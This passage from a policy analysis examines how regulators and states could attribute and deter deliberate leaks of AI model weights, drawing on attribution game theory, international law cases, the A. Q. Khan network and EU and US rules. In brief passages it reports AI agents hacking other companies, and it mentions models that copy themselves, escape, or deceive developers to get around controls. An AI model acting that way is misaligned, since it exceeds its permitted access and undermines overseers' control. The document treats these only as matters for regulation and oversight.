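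A developer that expects this has less to fear from leaking. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before. They find the same logic in real operations. According to American officials, Russian military hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of earlier attacks.

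Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for general readers, that concentrating only on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive. An enforcer that assumed every leak came from a careless customer would create the same problem. Evidence that points neatly to a customer with a bad record deserves extra checking, because the model predicts that attackers will imitate whoever is already most suspect.

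### When better detection weakens deterrence

In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the defender can correctly identify who was behind the newly detected ones, but can weaken it if their source is unclear.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented contest in which Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but every attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel attacks in 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 per cent. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but they look Saudi. This leaves Iran too unsure to retaliate against apparent Saudi attacks, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so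 Iran becomes too unsure to retaliate against apparent Israeli attacks as well, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

A similar problem could arise if an enforcer started scanning file-sharing sites and found many more leaked models, but could rarely trace them to a particular copy. These ambiguous cases could make it harder to trust the clues that had previously justified a penalty.

Stronger proof can also do harm if the defender comes to expect it. In another example, the United States sees attacks that appear to come from North Korean servers, and is fairly willing to retaliate. It then discovers code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of attacks. When the code is missing, an apparent attack now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate, and North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

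For leaks, the equivalent of that code would be a manager's message approving the leak. An enforcer that treated the lack of such a message as a sign of innocence could encourage leaks by developers who expect to leave none.

### How well the model fits weight leaks

Baliga and colleagues wrote about cyberwarfare and don't discuss AI models. Some of their assumptions carry over to leaks and others don't.

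| In the model | After a weight leak | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties could be responsible, and the evidence is uncertain | The source could be the developer, an insider, a recipient or a thief | Good |
| Punishing the wrong party is costly | An enforcer may fine a developer that was robbed | Good |
| The defender may not notice an attack | The public file is easy to notice, but the decision behind it is not | Partial |
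| The victim decides whether to retaliate | A separate enforcer decides, and the main suspect may be the victim | Poor |
| Attackers don't care whether anyone else is punished | A thief may be a rival that benefits if the developer is punished | Poor |
| Nobody can change how well the evidence works | The developer controls its own logs and security | Poor |

The hardest case is a developer whose weights were stolen. The other suspects in the model are potential attackers, so suspicion of them at least discourages attacks they might have made. If a developer would never leak its weights deliberately, there is no such leak to discourage. Fining it after a theft adds to its loss without deterring the thief. If the thief is a competitor, the chance that its rival will be fined could even make the theft more attractive.

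The threat of a penalty could still lead an honest developer to protect its weights better, since fewer thefts would mean fewer chances of a wrongful penalty. But a rule limited to proven intent is an indirect way to achieve this, because the developer would be penalized for a decision it never made.

The model also treats the rate of false alarms as fixed, whereas a developer can affect it through its own security. A developer can choose to leave its weights poorly protected, which makes an innocent leak more plausible and a deliberate one easier to disguise. If security improved across the industry, innocent leaks would become rarer and a deliberate leak would be harder to pass off as an accident. This fits the model's finding that fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence.

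### How suspects adapt to the evidence

Guilty developers can easily imitate innocent ones, for example by sending takedown requests, and this makes clues weaker and rarer. Suppose that before a ban, 40 per cent of guilty developers and 80 per cent of innocent ones would send a request. Guilty developers would then be three times as likely as innocent ones not to send one. If the ban raises these shares to 94 and 96 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.5. The enforcer would also see a missing request in only 6 per cent of deliberate leaks, down from 60 per cent.

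If guilty developers learned to avoid the clues, a larger share of those punished would be innocent. If the test then caught only 20 per cent of guilty developers but still condemned 5 per cent of innocent ones, 69 per cent of those punished would be innocent, up from 43 per cent in the original example.

Enforcers should therefore put more weight on evidence that is hard to fake or that someone outside the developer holds. A cloud provider's records from before the leak, for example, are better evidence than a statement the developer issued afterwards. An enforcer can also vary what it examines, so that developers can't prepare for one fixed list. But a developer must know the case against it in time to answer, and secret criteria would make answering harder for innocent developers as well as guilty ones.

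In the model, a defender that can commit to a retaliation policy in advance deters more attacks than one that decides afterwards. Its best policy may involve retaliating less after some signals. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either a moderate or a strong signal. With a commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the moderate one. A law on leaks could follow this pattern by announcing in advance a severe penalty for strong evidence of a decision to leak, and no punishment on suspicion alone.

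### Graded responses

An enforcer has other options besides a fine or prison. It can demand documents, inspect the developer's security, or suspend the developer's permission to send weights to new recipients. Whether it should act depends on the benefit of acting against a guilty developer (B) and the cost of acting against an innocent one (C). Acting is worthwhile if the chance of guilt is above:

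C ÷ (B + C)

If the harm of wrongly fining a developer is three times the benefit of correctly fining one, the enforcer should be at least 75 per cent sure that a leak was deliberate before imposing a fine. If the harm of an unnecessary inspection is only a ninth of the benefit of a useful one, being 10 per cent sure is enough to inspect. If one leak in ten is deliberate, that threshold would justify an inspection after almost any leak.

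European law already works in stages, with requests for information coming before formal proceedings. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the EU's AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about how developers protect their models from physical, human and AI-related risks. A developer can be fined for a false or incomplete answer, and the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. This helps when evidence is missing, because the office can punish a misleading reply without first proving anything about the event under investigation.

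Its legal reach is less certain. The AI Office is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). A law meant to permit inspections after a leak should do so explicitly.

The American response to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows the same progression from questions to penalties, although the breach did not involve leaked weights. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for information while the state was still deciding whether OpenAI was legally responsible. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that the subpoena was not a finding that the company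 had broken any rule.

By mid-November, California had sued OpenAI. ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the attorney general called the breach completely foreseeable and accused OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a defective environment without adequate supervision. OpenAI said it had investigated the problem and strengthened its safeguards. The reported accusations concern risk and supervision, so the state may not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the breach.

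Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware. American courts generally grant such orders only if the claimant is likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. This standard is lower than the one for a final judgment but higher than the one for a subpoena. After a leak, an injunction could stop the developer from handing out more copies of the weights while the inquiry continues, though it could not recover those already leaked.

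A temporary measure may still be very costly. If a developer earns $12 billion a year from its models, a month's suspension of all sales could cost it $1 billion, twice the fine in the earlier example. The Supreme Court noted in *Addington* that "civil labels and good intentions" did not excuse a state from providing criminal safeguards in juvenile courts. A suspension should likewise require serious proof, even if it is called precautionary. A short suspension of new transfers to recipients is easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban on selling access to the model.

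Milder responses can also weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that giving a defender a less destructive weapon may encourage attacks, because the defender is tempted to use it instead of the stronger one when the evidence is uncertain. An enforcer might likewise settle for an inspection and a promise of better security when it could have pursued a large fine. Unlike weapons, however, inspections produce evidence. If they raised the chance of proving intent from 20 to 30 per cent, the penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain would fall from $500 million to about $333 million. This helps only if the enforcer is still free and willing to seek the full penalty after the inspection.

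## When a state may be behind the leak

A government that wants a model's weights to become public can leave the publishing to a laboratory, a company or an individual and deny any part in it. Other governments then have to judge whether the leak was the state's own act, usually without any power to search its offices or question its officials.

Lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them that December, but international courts treat many of them as customary law. They make a state responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. No known treaty forbids open release, so a state could be behind a leak without breaching any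 clear obligation. The rules on attribution would matter much more if states agreed on a ban.

### State laboratories

Under article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's own conduct. Organs include ministries, armies, courts and regional governments, and a junior official's acts count as much as a minister's. A body that in fact works as part of the government is an organ even if the state's own law gives it some other status. An AI laboratory inside a defence ministry would almost certainly be an organ, but a university laboratory that depends on government grants might not be.

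Under Article 7, the acts of officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions still count as the state's if they were acting in an official capacity. Spain's government justified this rule in 1898 by saying that without it, there would usually be no way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. A deniable leak creates the same difficulty, which the rule largely removes for state organs.

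The dispute would then be about whether the person acted officially or privately. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that their rank gave them. By the same reasoning, if the director of a state laboratory defied the ministry's orders and had the weights put on a public server, the leak would probably be the state's act. The state would have a better defence if a technician took a copy home and posted it out of personal conviction, even though the technician got the file through an official job.

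### Subsidised and state-owned firms

A private company's conduct is not normally attributed to the state. Article 8 makes an exception when the company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the leak itself, not just to the company's general business.

The leading case on control is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). It concerns the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s with American money, training and weapons. The court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for everything they did. According to a passage in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook, even general control over a highly dependent force was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that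 the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the alleged violations took place.

In 1999 an appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal preferred "overall control", a looser test than effective control, when deciding whether an armed conflict was international. But the International Court of Justice kept to effective control for state responsibility in a 2007 judgment.

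Subsidies fall well short of either test. A government is not responsible for an AI firm's leak of its weights just because it pays for the firm's data centre, owns 30 per cent of its shares and appoints two of its directors. Even full ownership may not be enough. When Iran's national oil company seized a foreign firm's property, a tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure.

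A message from an official telling the firm to leave the weights on an open server would be very different, because it concerns the leak. A hint that a leak would be welcome is harder to classify, because it may not amount to an instruction. If it doesn't, the leak remains the firm's act. But the hint is still an act of the state, as American support for the contras was, and it could breach a treaty that forbade governments to encourage leaks.

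### Governments that praise a leak afterwards

Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for a private act if it acknowledges and adopts the act as its own, but approval alone isn't enough. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 as Iran's act. It held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities decided to continue it.

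A state does not adopt a leak merely because a minister congratulates the leaker. It probably does if the government calls the leaked model its own gift to the world and offers official downloads. Timing is the harder problem, because an upload may be complete within hours, and the government would then be adopting an act that had already ended. However, tribunals have sometimes given adoption retroactive effect when it was clear and unqualified.

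The Commission's commentary also suggests that a state's later adoption of an act can make up for uncertain evidence that the state directed it. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi official, in Buenos Aires. Israel called them volunteers and neither admitted nor denied complicity, but it then put Eichmann on trial. It could not do so without showing that it had accepted the result of the capture. A government behind a leak gets what it wants as soon as the weights are public and can stay silent, so article 11 will rarely apply if it is careful.

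### The mines in the Corfu Channel

A state can also be responsible for what it allows others to do. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain reported 44 deaths and 42 injuries. It argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, and called as a witness a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships. In the *Corfu Channel case* (1949), the International Court of Justice found this evidence too weak for such a grave charge and concluded that the minelayers remained unknown.

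Albania lost anyway, because the Court found that it must have known about the minefield. The judges inferred this from two groups of facts, without a document or confession.

The first was how Albania behaved. It kept a close watch on the strait and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. When British minesweepers found the minefield in November, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about whoever had mined its waters, and it opened no inquiry. The Court thought this made sense if Albania knew about the operation and wanted to keep it secret.

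The second was how easily Albania could have seen the minelaying. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the coast, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Experts working for the Court sent a blacked-out boat past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night. Observers at the post heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could see the boat clearly.

The Court held that Albania should have warned shipping. It relied partly on "every State's obligation not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania's control of the territory did not by itself prove that it knew, nor did it shift the burden of proof. But a victim usually can't gather evidence inside another state's borders, so the Court allowed victims to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

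A government that monitors a laboratory's network and sees several terabytes leave overnight would be in much the same position as Albania. A government that doesn't monitor the network would be harder to hold responsible, so a duty that depends on knowledge gives it little reason to start monitoring.

### Why a duty of care needs less proof

The standard of proof in the *Corfu Channel* case was about as strict as in a criminal trial. Britain could meet that standard because it had to prove only that Albania knew about the mines, not who had laid them or on whose behalf.

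A breach of a duty of care, which international lawyers call due diligence, may be easier still to prove, but it may also bring a weaker remedy. A state breaches this duty if it should have known of a danger and failed to take reasonable steps against it. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the Court refused to attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed or effectively controlled the killers. It still found that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. For that, it was enough that Serbia should have been aware of the serious danger and had not used its influence. But the Court awarded no compensation for this breach because nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted the killings.

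An invented example shows why the choice of duty can matter. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure that leaked weights came from a firm in a particular country. If the weights did come from that firm, there is a 30 per cent chance that the government ordered the leak and an 80 per cent chance that it ignored clear warnings about the firm's security. The probability is then 27 per cent that the government ordered the leak and 72 per cent that it neglected the danger. An enforcer could establish neglect but not an order on the balance of probabilities, and could establish neither under the standard used in the *Corfu Channel* case.

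A duty of care also has to protect something specific, and it is unclear what right of another state a leak would violate. Albania's duty protected ships that had a right to pass. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts involving information technology. That norm is voluntary, and a leak counts as a wrongful act only if some other rule makes it one. Domestic laws that require developers to protect their weights don't provide that rule, because they bind companies and not foreign governments.

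### The A. Q. Khan network

The closest precedent for a deniable leak by a state involves nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, worked in the Netherlands for URENCO, a company that enriches uranium. Litwak recounts in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* how Khan returned to Pakistan in the 1970s with stolen designs for centrifuges, the machines that concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. He went on to run the country's enrichment programme from a state laboratory that was later named after him. He also built an international network that supplied other countries:

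- Iran received bomb-related drawings, centrifuge parts and a secret list of suppliers. Pakistani designs became the basis for much of its enrichment programme.
- North Korea received enrichment technology, and reportedly gave Pakistan ballistic-missile technology in return.
- Libya paid about $100 million, starting in the mid-1990s, for some 4,000 centrifuges and drawings for making crude warheads. It lacked the scientists to use them, and much of the equipment never left its crates.

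British and American intelligence services had penetrated the network by 2003. That October, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was diverted to Italy and searched. Libya agreed in December to give up its weapons programmes, and the inspections that followed produced more evidence against Khan.

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. He took full responsibility and said that the government had not authorised the transfers. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan remained under house arrest until 2009, but Pakistan never let American investigators question him directly.

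Musharraf assured President George W. Bush that no Pakistani officials had been involved. According to Litwak, many experts on Pakistan doubted this and thought officials must at least have acquiesced. The reported exchange with North Korea is the strongest reason for doubt, because Khan's state laboratory used the missile technology to build a missile for Pakistan's armed forces. Pakistan said it had paid for the technology in cash. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. Pakistan denied this, and Khan by then had a strong interest in shifting the blame. There is no settled public account of who authorised which transfers.

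### What Washington accepted

A week after the confession, Bush described the network in a speech and cited Musharraf's promise to share what Pakistan learned from Khan. He did not punish Pakistan. In March 2004, six weeks after the pardon, his secretary of state announced that the United States would make Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally", a status that eases military cooperation.

The United States sanctioned narrower targets. In March 2003 it had already sanctioned Khan's laboratory, but over missile technology from North Korea. In January 2009 it sanctioned Khan, 12 other people and three companies for their part in the network.

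According to Litwak, the United States held back because it wanted Pakistan's help against terrorism and information about how far the technology had spread, and it might have lost both by imposing sanctions. Musharraf also could do little against Khan, whom many Pakistanis regarded as a national hero. The story of a scientist acting alone allowed the two governments to keep working together, whether or not either fully believed it.

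Better evidence might not have changed that decision, and it might not have supported a legal claim either. Khan ran a state laboratory for most of the period, so under article 7 Pakistan could not have escaped responsibility just by saying that he had disobeyed instructions. But Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is unclear which of its international obligations the sales would have breached. An enforcer could have attributed the sales to Pakistan without being able to show that they were unlawful.

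### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council filled part of that gap with Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, less than three months after the pardon. The resolution binds every UN member, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It forbids states from supporting non-state actors, such as terrorist groups or private smugglers, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to maintain "appropriate effective measures to account for and secure" such weapons and related materials, and to enforce border and export controls.

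A state can breach the duty to account for and secure materials without intending anyone to obtain them. If a few kilograms of plutonium disappear from a laboratory that kept no inventory, other states can point to the lack of an inventory without establishing whether the plutonium was sold, stolen or miscounted.

The resolution has weaknesses as a model for enforcement. It doesn't define "appropriate" or "effective", and it sets no penalty. A Security Council committee reviews states' reports on what they have done but doesn't prosecute violations, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto sanctions.

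Resolution 1540 was adopted in 2004 and does not mention AI. Its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce the weapons it covers. If a country listed certain model weights, a lawyer might argue that the resolution required the country to secure them, at least if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. This argument is untested, and most uses of a general model have nothing to do with such weapons.

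### Should a state answer for stolen nuclear material?

After the attacks of September 2001, American scholars debated a much harsher approach. Anders Corr proposed a "negligence doctrine" for nuclear terrorism in the Nonproliferation Review (2005). Threats may not work against terrorists who cannot be found or are willing to die, so Corr argued that the United States should deter the state that had failed to secure the material. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator with North Korea in 1994, made a similar case in 2006 under the name "expanded deterrence". He proposed threatening retaliation against states whose material reached terrorists, whether through deliberate transfer or poor security.

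Such a doctrine is attractive for deniable acts because a state would face retaliation whether there was a sale or a theft, so it would gain nothing by passing off one as the other. It would also have more reason to pay for guards, inventories and checks on staff.

One objection is that the doctrine punishes victims. Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, warned that it could lead the United States to attack Russia or Pakistan over material stolen from them. A fairer version would excuse states that had taken proper care. Decker (2011) discusses an established "gold standard" for securing nuclear materials, and a state that suffered a theft could compare its precautions with that standard.

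Critics also doubt that anyone would believe the threat. Litwak argues that the United States would not plausibly launch a nuclear attack on Russia over a stolen Russian weapon, because Russia could destroy the United States in return. He would reserve the threat to end a regime for deliberate transfers, for instance by North Korea. He adds that threatening Russia over theft could be counterproductive. One danger is that a government that expects retaliation will hide a theft instead of warning others. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) favours better tools for tracing nuclear material but considers their deterrent value uncertain.

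Even threats against deliberate transfers can be hard to carry out. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush said he would hold the country "fully accountable" for passing nuclear material to anyone. In 2007 his administration received evidence that North Korea had supplied Syria with a prototype reactor. It hesitated to attack Syria, partly because its intelligence about Iraqi weapons had been so wrong. Israel bombed the site that September. A year later Washington took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, although North Korea's account of its nuclear history had left out its exports.

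Most of these objections concern military retaliation. They are weaker against trade restrictions, inspections or a suspension of technical cooperation, which a state could credibly impose for carelessness and lift if security improved.

### How often investigators trace attacks

In the Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that fear of anonymous nuclear attacks is exaggerated. A leader would give terrorists a bomb only in the hope of escaping retaliation, and that hope would be unrealistic.

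The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* reports that Lieber and Press examined more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008. Investigators were much more likely to identify the perpetrators of deadlier attacks. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the identification rate was 40 per cent for attacks that killed no more than four people and 73 per cent for those that killed more than 100. Lieber and Press put the rate at 97 per cent for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

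Once the terrorists are identified, they expect tracing them to their sponsor to be easy. Few states sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. A state would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, which would make the connection easier to find. By their count, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

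The 97 per cent figure measures only how often investigators identified the attackers. Lieber and Press link attackers to their sponsors by arguing from motives and known relationships, and give no comparable success rate for that step. The imperfect-attribution model shows that a short list of suspects can also mislead. In the Khan case everyone knew who had run the network, but the government's role remained in dispute.

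Their conclusion also doesn't weaken Corr's main concern. If states won't deliberately give terrorists nuclear weapons, terrorists are more likely to get material by stealing it, which makes it more important to settle who should be held responsible for poor security.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must take | 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium or 5–10 kg of plutonium for one bomb | One copy of a file |
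| What the owner notices | A shortage, if the inventory is accurate | Perhaps nothing, because the original is still there |
| How investigators trace it | Isotopes may point to a reactor or enrichment plant | Fingerprints may point to a developer, and individual marks to a copy |
| Who must help | Smugglers, or a terrorist group that can deliver a bomb | Possibly nobody |
| Whether anyone can recover it | Yes, if police find it in time | No, once people have downloaded it |

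These differences limit what a rule on weights can borrow from Resolution 1540. Counting nuclear material can reveal a loss, but counting the known copies of a file can't reveal an unrecorded one. To "account for" weights, a state would have to ensure that developers logged access and transfers and that someone checked the logs.

Nuclear investigators also have more history to learn from. Bunn's *Beyond Crises* discusses 18 publicly listed incidents involving material that could be used in a weapon. Three were accidental losses and 15 involved theft and smuggling, although five of those involved less than a gram. The list is incomplete, and the International Atomic Energy Agency stopped updating it publicly after 2008, but it gives investigators some idea of how material escapes, which nobody yet has for weights.

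Lieber and Press's figures probably don't apply to leaks. Lieber and Press think those responsible for deadly attacks are often identified because governments put so much effort into finding them. A leak causes no immediate deaths, and any later harm may be hard to trace to it, so other states may be less willing to spend years on an investigation or risk a quarrel with a powerful government. A state can also leak weights without a trusted partner whose history might expose it.

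Isotopes in nuclear material or fingerprints in model weights can show where the material came from, but not whether a government allowed its release. Lieber and Press think that intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies matter more than nuclear forensics, and the same is likely to be true of tracing leaked weights.

The drawings are the part of the Khan case that most resembles a leak. Inspectors could remove Libya's centrifuges, but a drawing can be copied as easily as a file of weights. Swiss investigators later found electronic designs for a nuclear weapon on network members' computers. Switzerland destroyed the files it had seized, but nobody could be sure no other copies existed.

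## Duties that apply however the weights got out

Some laws already treat a loss of weights much as Resolution 1540 treats a loss of plutonium, by requiring the developer to keep the weights secure and report certain losses. An enforcer can then act on poor precautions or a late report without finding out whether anyone wanted the leak. The European Union has the broadest such duties. American law has more gaps, because California's reporting duty mostly covers leaks that injure someone and the federal government dropped its export control on weights without ever enforcing it.

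### The security duty in the EU's AI Act

The relevant duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export controls. The experts who drafted the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

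Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* doesn't mention leaks, but the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's preamble, lists "accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases" and theft among the dangers that developers should consider. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The Commission can therefore examine a developer's precautions after any leak, before it knows whether a careless engineer, a disloyal engineer or a thief caused it.

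The Commission can fine developers only if they broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", according to the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. The European Commission's *Article 101* shows that this condition still applies after the amendments of July 2026. A developer that took adequate precautions and still lost its weights to a first-rate intelligence service should therefore not be fined.

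Negligence is usually easier to prove than intent, so a smaller penalty can deter a leak. Suppose again that a developer would gain $100 million from a leak, and that the enforcer could prove intent in 20 per cent of cases but negligence in 60 per cent. The penalty needed to deter the leak falls from $500 million to about $167 million. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover reaches that sum at a turnover of about $5.6 billion instead of nearly $17 billion. However, a developer with excellent security could leak the weights through an authorised account without any of its precautions being faulty. It would then have to explain the activity recorded in its own good logs.

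The duty has gaps in timing and scope. The AI Office can enforce the rules against new models from 2026 but against existing ones only from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It is also unclear how far the Act protects a model that the developer has never placed on the European market, and a company's most capable model is often one it has not yet released.

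### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Companies that sign it must name the kinds of attacker they intend to withstand. For unreleased weights, they also undertake to:

- keep a register of every device and location where the weights are stored;
- set up alerts for copying to devices that the company doesn't manage;
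- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit;
- limit access to the people and software that need it, and check this at least every six months;
- run background checks on employees and contractors who might obtain the weights.

A company may replace one of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

The register would be especially useful after a leak, because a mark in the file may identify the copy and the register would show where that copy was supposed to be. Requiring a register also removes an advantage of keeping poor records. A court can't infer much from logs that a developer never kept, but failing to keep a register would itself break a signatory's commitment.

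The Code's definition of "insider threats" covers accidental leakage, models that copy themselves, and hostile operations by "senior management". A company whose executives arranged a leak would thus have failed to guard against a danger it had promised to address. It could defend itself by blaming one executive who acted alone only if it had taken adequate precautions against such a person.

### Reporting a leak within five days

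A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. The report must cover the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the records for at least five years.

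Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have one less excuse for not reporting. An early report also commits the developer to an account of events before the developer knows what investigators will find. If that account later proves inconsistent with the access logs, the enforcer has new evidence and may have grounds for a penalty.

A developer could still dispute whether a leak was reportable. The Code defines exfiltration as access or transfer from "secure storage" by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor". A researcher who posts a copy that the developer sent him may not fit this definition, because he was authorised to hold the file, though not to pass it on.

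The developer might also argue that a leak is not a "serious incident" until it causes harm. The AI Act defines that term by harms such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and its definitions prevail over the Code's. But the Code expressly lists exfiltration, so a signatory making this argument would be contradicting its own commitment. A developer that had not signed could make the argument more easily.

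### How open release ends the security duty

Signatories must protect a model's weights until they are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". A developer can therefore publish its weights without breaking any security commitment, but it may have broken several if an engineer posts them first.

This result has some justification, because a signatory may release a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable, and a leak bypasses that judgement. The signatory must also normally give the AI Office a report justifying the judgement by the time the model goes on the market. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, would have been large enough for these rules to apply. If the torrent of July 2024 was genuine, the leak could have been a breach even though Meta published the same weights the next day.

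Where open release is legal, a developer that wants its weights to be public has little reason to fake a leak, since a leak adds the risk of a fine. A ban on open release would give it a reason, because a leak that nobody could prove was deliberate would be punished only as a breach of the security duty. If the fine for breaking the ban was heavy, a faked leak would carry the lower expected penalty unless the fine for poor security was also high.

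The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, regardless of who made them available. Under a literal reading, the leak of one leading model would free the developers of every weaker model from this commitment, including the leaker's rivals. A regulator could reasonably count only authorised releases, but the text doesn't require that. Article 55 would still apply, because the exemption is only in the Code.

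### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added this condition. If a developer's best model leaked onto a public torrent, the developer could have nothing to report until somebody was hurt and someone connected the injury to the leak.

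An escape by the model itself might be reportable sooner. The law also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These incidents are reportable even if no one is injured.

California's other duties may be more useful after a leak. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" against transfer by "internal or external parties". A leak can therefore reveal a violation even if it injures nobody. But each developer writes its own framework, and vague commitments are hard to violate.

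These large developers also must not make materially false statements about their compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed after a leak to have followed its framework would risk a further penalty. The law also protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, which may help investigators find witnesses.

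New York's RAISE Act initially used a broader definition. As passed in June 2025, it covered theft, "inadvertent release" and "escape" of weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Later amendments rebuilt much of the act on California's model and appear to have added its injury condition. They kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

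Under Illinois's SB 315, too, an enforcer should first check whether a leak must injure someone before the developer has to report it.

| | EU, under the Code | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Reportable loss of weights | Exfiltration by the model or an unauthorised actor | Unauthorised access or exfiltration that causes death or injury | Apparently the same as California |
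| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's penalty would hardly deter a deliberate leak. Even if punishment were certain, the state would have to prove more than 100 separate violations for the penalties to exceed a gain of $100 million.

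### American export controls

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted any model less capable than the best open one, and any model already "published". The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time.

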